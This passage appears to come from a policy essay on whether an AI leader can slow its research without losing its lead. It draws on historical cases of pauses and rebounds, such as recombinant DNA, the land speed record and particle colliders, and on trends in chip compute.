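If the leader stops and the follower continues at full speed, the lead lasts six months. If the leader drops to half speed, the lead lasts a year. The table also includes a case in which half of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and that half slows when the leader does.

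| Leader's speed | Lead lasts, if the follower is independent | Lead lasts, if half its progress depends on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (stops) | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 0.75 | 24 months | 48 months |

The real figures could be quite different, because a Chinese developer short of chips might not reach full speed, and one that used AI to do its research might exceed it. A leader that has only slowed down can also speed up again before it loses its lead, if it notices in time that the lead is shrinking. Boeing could not do this when Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, because it no longer had a supersonic airliner programme.

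A slowdown may not stay temporary, though. Heninger argues that temporary bans tend to last, because the people who won them are still there when they expire and the industry that opposed them is weaker. As an example of a ban that did end, he cites the temporary halt that the National Academy of Sciences called in 1974 to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the next year, and the experiments resumed under strict guidelines that regulators later relaxed in part. This is a better precedent for pacing than either megaproject, since the laboratories stayed open and the scientists went back to work. But researchers in other countries largely observed the halt as well, so it doesn't show what a rival would do.

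### Does progress catch up after a pause?

If work on a technology stops while its inputs improve, the technology might leap forward once work resumes. In AI, people worry that chips would keep improving during a pause and that developers would then use them all at once, leaving safety researchers little time to react. People call this a hardware overhang. A rebound would also help a leader that had slowed down regain its position.

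Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts, concludes that there are no good historical examples. He went through several hundred graphs of technical progress, from a database of 135 technologies and a set of 21 case studies, looking for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then unusually fast growth back towards the trend.

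The land speed record came closest to catching up fully after a pause that had no technical cause. Drivers set no new record between 1939 and 1947 and made little progress until 1963, because the war and its aftermath had diverted industry to other work. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. Optical cables did catch up completely, but their pause had a technical cause, since engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation would work.

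Heninger also found slow and fast periods in the energy of particle accelerators, and attributes them entirely to old designs reaching their limits and new ones replacing them. His explanation leaves out the 1993 vote to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider, which was at least partly the kind of outside cause he was looking for. Collider energies did not catch up with their earlier trend afterwards. The record grew sevenfold from the Tevatron's 1.8 TeV in 1986 to the LHC's 13 TeV in 2015, whereas the earlier trend of a tenfold rise every 13 years would have produced about a 170-fold increase.

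He suggests several reasons why rebounds are rare. Bans seldom end completely. Investors leave a field that has lost its promise, and students choose other careers. The inputs may also stop improving if the paused industry was their main customer, as AI is for the most advanced chips. For nuclear power, he notes, even enthusiasts hope only that lighter regulation would make reactors ten times cheaper. Nobody expects reactors to become a million times cheaper, as they would be if the trend of the 1960s had continued to the present.

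His search is useful but limited, because long pauses with an outside cause are rare, and a few hundred graphs may contain only a handful of real tests. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog also objects that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

The objection is stronger against pacing than against a full stop. Heninger's reasons depend on a loss of money, people and demand for chips, but a paced industry keeps its customers and keeps buying hardware to serve them. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that continued through a year of slower research, American laboratories could return to full speed with far more compute than they had when they slowed down.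 They would be in a better position to recover a lost lead than Boeing or the Texas laboratory was, but the extra compute would also make a sudden jump in their models' abilities more likely.
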